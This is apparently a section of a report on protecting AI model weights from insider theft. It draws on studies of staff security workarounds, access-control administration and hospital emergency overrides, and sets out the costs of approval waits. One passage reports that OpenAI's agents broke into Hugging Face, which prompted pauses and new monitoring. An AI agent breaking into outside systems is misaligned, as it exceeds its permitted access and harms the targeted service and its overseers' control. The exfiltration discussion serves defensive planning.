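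Logs were less useful for proving why Ding uploaded the files. In August 2026 the judge threw out his seven espionage convictions but left the seven for trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The uploads in question ended in spring 2023, but the judge found signs of a relevant intent only from the last months of that year, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

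The stolen secrets concerned chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them. The government's general description does not mention model weights. Weights would have been harder to take this way, because 2 TB is too much to paste into a notes program, and converting the files to another format does not hide their size. A thief with 587 days could still send them out slowly. If the thief were a researcher with a valid approval, the read log would contain nothing unusual.

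A company could try to find such a person by scoring how employees behave, but real cases are so rare that most alarms would be false, as with single reads. Suppose a program gives a weekly score to each of the 300 employees who can request access to the weights. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the scores, the company would have about 156 false alarms a year, or about three innocent employees to investigate every week.

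## Studies of how staff respond when the secure route is slow

Many employees who break an access rule are trying to get their work done. *Comply or die is dead* analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for not following security policies and found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. A researcher may keep a private copy of a checkpoint only to avoid waiting for approval every morning, but the copy is as useful to a thief as the original.

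### Workarounds in offices

Employees seem willing to put only limited effort into security. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 people at two large companies and found that they weighed the burden of complying against the benefit to themselves. They concluded that people comply up to a threshold of effort and less reliably beyond it. Password rules, training courses and checkpoint approvals probably all count toward the same threshold, so a researcher may skip a reasonable approval step because other rules have already used up their patience. The 17 interviews cannot establish how many minutes a day employees will give to security.

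Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational organisation. The table shows how many raised each problem or workaround.

| What participants described | Participants (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Security mechanisms that blocked a task | 53 |
| Security rules that made a task slower | 47 |
| Unofficial methods for getting past a block | 43 |
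| Their own solutions when IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 |
| Writing down passwords for accounts they rarely used | 37 |
| Use of colleagues' accounts because access took too long | 13 |
| Local copies of files because of connection problems | 12 |

The last two are the most relevant to checkpoints. One participant described a new team member who waited about four months for access, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it. If a researcher lends a colleague an approved session in this way, the approval and the log both name the lender instead of the person reading the checkpoint. Another participant copied large files to a laptop to work on them because the network was slow, and moved them back at the end of the day.

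More security training would probably not have prevented these workarounds. All 118 people knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. In most of the study's examples, people seemed to know that their workaround was insecure but gave reasons for using it. One employee used an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker than following the policy, then deleted the files, but admitted that this was not perfect. A researcher might similarly copy a checkpoint to a team folder, intending to delete it later.

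The counts are not reliable estimates of how common each workaround is. The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The interviewers did not press anyone to admit breaking a rule, so some workarounds may have gone unmentioned.

*The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* reports similar evidence from 32 staff at two organisations, who kept a diary of their passwords for a week. The staff generally cared about security, but the policies were too inflexible for their tasks and made them less productive.

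Employees also described rules that worked. Nineteen of the 118 said they behaved securely when it took minimal effort or came with something they had to do anyway. In a new wing with shared desks, for example, people could not leave papers out because they might sit elsewhere the next day. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) makes the same point about defaults, that people are much more likely to act securely if the insecure option takes more time or effort.

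### Administrators and exceptions

Slow access is also a problem for the people who manage permissions. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most managed doors and keys, and a few managed file systems.

None of the administrators liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. One refused to put any into the access system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms, and the system had no record of these exceptions. The same could happen at an AI company that refused all one-off permissions. A helpful administrator might start fetching checkpoints for colleagues, and the read log would then show only the administrator.

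People also kept permissions they no longer needed. Six administrators described staff changes that nobody had told them about. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, where an employee moved from a compliance job to a trading job, kept his old access and made trades that lost $7.2 billion. One of the universities avoided much of the work of updating permissions by connecting its door system to the registrar's records, which automatically added new people and removed those who had left. A similar feed from staff records could remove a researcher from run 42's team on the day they change jobs.

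A more convenient access system can lead people to set stricter rules. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) compared the access rules that people in an office wanted with the ones they put in place. With a more flexible system, people chose less permissive rules that suited their needs better. Someone who can easily open one room for one colleague has less reason to hand out a key.

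### Emergency access in hospitals

Many hospital patient record systems let doctors and nurses override the normal access rules in an emergency by approving their own exceptions. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of one such system and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

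*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites an earlier Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The 12,298 people who did so were about 45 per cent of the system's users. An alarm for each self-authorisation would have been worthless, because almost half of the users would have set it off.

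One possible remedy is to link access to a task instead of a job title. Under Norway's decision-based access, a decision to treat a patient opens the record to the staff involved. With the older role-based rules, checking even a few per cent of the exceptions at a large hospital would have taken a great deal of work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the switch to decision-based access and predicted that it would save staff considerable time and probably reduce this auditing burden.

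For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* ("Access control for electronic patient records"), Hystad (2014) surveyed users and system managers of decision-based access in several rounds and drew reports from a hospital's database. In practice, staff still needed many exceptions, partly because the rules did not fit the way treatment crossed departments, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs. Research projects also cross teams, so a rule that limits each checkpoint to the team that trained it would probably need many exceptions.

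The override logs were still useful to Rostad and Edsberg, who used the informative reasons staff had entered as a starting point for working out which access the normal rules should allow. If half of an AI company's emergency requests come from people debugging failed evaluations, the company needs a normal access route for debugging.

### The cost of a 40-minute wait

Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each make three requests a day for access to weights. They wait a total of 400 hours a day if each request takes 40 minutes, and 20 hours if each takes two minutes.

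The 400 hours equal a full working day for 50 people, but the company does not lose all of that time, because researchers can do other work while they wait. Each researcher still spends two hours a day unable to do what they had planned, or 40 hours over 20 working days.

A researcher can avoid most of this with one approved read. Copying the 2 TB of run 42's weights to a team folder takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and can run unattended. After that, the whole team can load the copy without asking anyone.

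The policy doesn't cover the copy because the storage system applies the rules of whichever folder a file is in. Run 42's folder requires two-party approval and an expiring credential, but the team folder may be open to 30 people at all times. The copy also remains if the company withdraws the researcher's access to run 42 or deletes the original checkpoint.

The log does not help much either. It records the approved read as usual. Later reads of the copy, if the company logs them at all, appear as reads of an ordinary research file, and nothing identifies that file to the alarm program as weights.

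The company may even think its security has improved, because it receives fewer approval requests. If 100 of the researchers each keep a copy, the copies take up 200 TB, only about 4 per cent of the space that 360 saved checkpoints of run 42 would fill, so the storage bill may not reveal them. A better sign would be an evaluation job that produces scores for run 42 without a matching read in the log, since it must have got the weights from somewhere else.

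Cutting the wait to two minutes makes an unofficial copy less tempting, but sixty requests a month would still take two hours, far longer than it takes to start a copy. The company therefore also has to make unofficial copies harder to create, for example by stopping research jobs from writing checkpoint-sized files to team folders.

### Measures that make the permitted route fast

Job templates can spare researchers from handling credentials at all. The researcher enters the run and the checkpoint, and the template fills in the service account and other settings the token service needs. A good template can spread the safe method through a company as easily as copied configuration files spread keys. Engineers have to update the templates whenever the cluster or the training software changes. A mistake in a template, such as a service account with too many permissions, affects every job that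 uses the template.

With a standard loading function, a researcher can request a checkpoint in one line of code. The function gets the credential, renews it when needed and loads the weights in the right arrangement for the machines. It can also keep recently used weights in a protected store near the processors, so that reading them again is as fast as reading a private copy. The function takes a lot of work to maintain because it has to support every model format in use. If it can't load a new model design, someone may write a script within a day that copies the raw files instead.

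The company can also block the creation of long-lived keys. The block takes little work to maintain once every tool can use short-lived credentials, but older tools that accept only a fixed key would stop working. Engineers have to replace those tools or manage a list of exceptions with end dates. Anthropic has acknowledged the same problem with its own controls. If the company imposes the block before the replacement works, people are likely to share the keys they already have.

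Pre-approved roles reduce how often staff have to wait. Two people approve a two-week role for a researcher on run 42, and the researcher then opens each session in a few seconds with a security key. The table compares this with approving every request.

| Arrangement | Approvals per day | Wait for each | Total wait per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every request | 600 | 40 minutes | 400 hours |
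| Faster approval for every request | 600 | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Approval of each role every two weeks | 20 | 40 minutes | 13 hours |

Slow approvals every two weeks take less time overall than fast approvals for every request. But all 200 researchers then have access on any given day, so a thief can choose from 200 accounts. This is close to the standing access that RAND's SL3 rules out. A safer version would let people with the role start evaluation jobs but not read the files directly. The company also has to help people find the narrowest role, which OpenAI's AccessManager is meant to do with suggestions from a language model.

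An inference service removes the need for the files in many cases. The researcher sends text to a running copy of the checkpoint and gets back answers, or perhaps selected values from inside the model. The main drawback is the hardware required. Each running copy of the example model uses 32 processors, so keeping ten checkpoints available would occupy at least 320. The service could load checkpoints only on request, but the first user would have to wait. Researchers who want to change the model's internals would need extra functions, and security staff would have to check that none of them leaks the weights.

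Whether this is worth the money depends on how much of the waiting is lost work. The five engineers who maintain the templates and the loading function work a combined 40 hours a day. Cutting each wait from 40 minutes to two saves 380 hours of waiting a day. If a tenth of that waiting is lost work, researchers regain 38 hours, slightly less than the engineers spend. The company would then have to justify employing the engineers on the grounds that researchers make fewer copies.

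### OpenAI's experience in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that meeting new security standards in the company's research environments took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The changes included stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable.

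Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. A month later, many jobs involving its unreleased model Astra were still paused because engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met the new requirements. Safety and alignment research had priority.

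This order of work gives researchers a stronger reason to help with the move than a rule with a six-month deadline would, because the paused jobs they depend on cannot keep using the old route. It also gives them a strong reason to look for a way around the pause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried.

OpenAI gives few figures for the burden of its new safeguards. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. It also paused some reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development for safety reasons, and that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

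The post does not mention weights or checkpoints, and most of the changes restrict what models and jobs can do, so it is weak evidence about the burden of approving people's requests to read files. But it shows that a leading developer will accept long delays, at least for a few weeks, when it considers the danger serious enough.

### Approval fatigue and useful delays

Fast approvals may also be careless, since a request that takes two minutes in total leaves the approver less than that to check it. At 600 requests a day, nearly all of them genuine, approvers can easily get into the habit of approving without reading. NIST has warned of the same problem with requests from AI agents.

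The best evidence for this habit comes from reviews of existing permissions. Bauer and colleagues interviewed an administrator who sent out monthly lists of who could open which doors. Two people who regularly received such lists checked them only once or twice a year, though they said they would like to check more often. When they did check, they occasionally found someone who should not have had access. The meaningless reasons in the hospital logs are also evidence of the habit, since staff had learned to fill in the field without explaining anything.

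Neither study measured how often people immediately approve a bad request. A company could measure this by adding a few fake requests that its approvers ought to refuse. With three a day, it would have about 60 results a month. If approvers approve half of them, requiring a second person's approval adds much less protection than the policy suggests. The tests would take some of the approvers' time and might annoy them.

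Fewer requests would let approvers be more careful. Reviewing 600 requests a day at two minutes each takes 20 hours, which is enough time to spend an hour on each of 20 requests. Software can decide routine cases by checking that the job exists and needs that checkpoint. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but it checks only what its designers thought of.

For a few requests, a long delay is useful. Suppose a company's staff need to copy a full set of weights out of the cluster four times a month. A 24-hour wait for each copy causes little disruption, because staff can usually plan such work. The company can notify the requester and their team through a separate channel as soon as the request arrives. If a thief has taken over the requester's account, its real owner then has a day to object. RAND recommends a similar 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive code at SL4.

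The delay works only if there is no easier way to get the file. An engineer who needs a copy tonight might use emergency access or ask an administrator, and the hospital studies suggest that an easy override can become the normal route. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that strict technical blocks may stop workarounds from developing, but warn that they also cause resentment and make staff more resistant to other rules. To protect a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a company may reasonably accept some resentment over four requests a month, but this would be harder to accept with 600 requests a day.

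### From offices and hospitals to AI laboratories

None of these studies covered an AI company. The 13 administrators worked for universities and non-profit organisations, and hospitals have different priorities. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that doctors and nurses must be able to bypass access control in a crisis, because getting the information matters more than privacy. According to Hystad, most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but health care always allows it.

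An AI company can deny access more often than a hospital can, and it needs much less emergency access for people. A researcher who cannot read a checkpoint loses an afternoon of work, whereas denying access in a hospital can delay a patient's treatment. Training jobs cannot wait as long as researchers can, but a job with its own workload identity can restart without an emergency override.

Hospital work and AI research are both hard to predict. A doctor may not know in advance which records they will need to treat a patient, and a researcher tracing a fault in run 42 may not know which of its checkpoints contains the cause. Rules written for planned tasks will sometimes not cover the access they need.

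The problem may be worse in AI laboratories than in the offices studied. The employees in the 2014 study included people in marketing, finance and customer service, and one of them had learned to get a file past a filter by changing its extension. AI researchers write programs for a living, so one of them can turn a workaround into a script in an hour and share it with the whole team.

There are also reasons to expect better behaviour from researchers at an AI company. They know how valuable the weights are, and they might lose their jobs if caught with an unauthorised copy. They may also work closely enough with the security team to get a slow process fixed, whereas eight participants in the multinational felt that nobody acted on the security problems they reported.

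A company could settle some of this by giving the new loading function to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and searching every team's storage for stray checkpoints three months later. It would also have to count requests to read weights and measure the waits in both groups, because a team that had no reason to read weights during those months would have no copies either.
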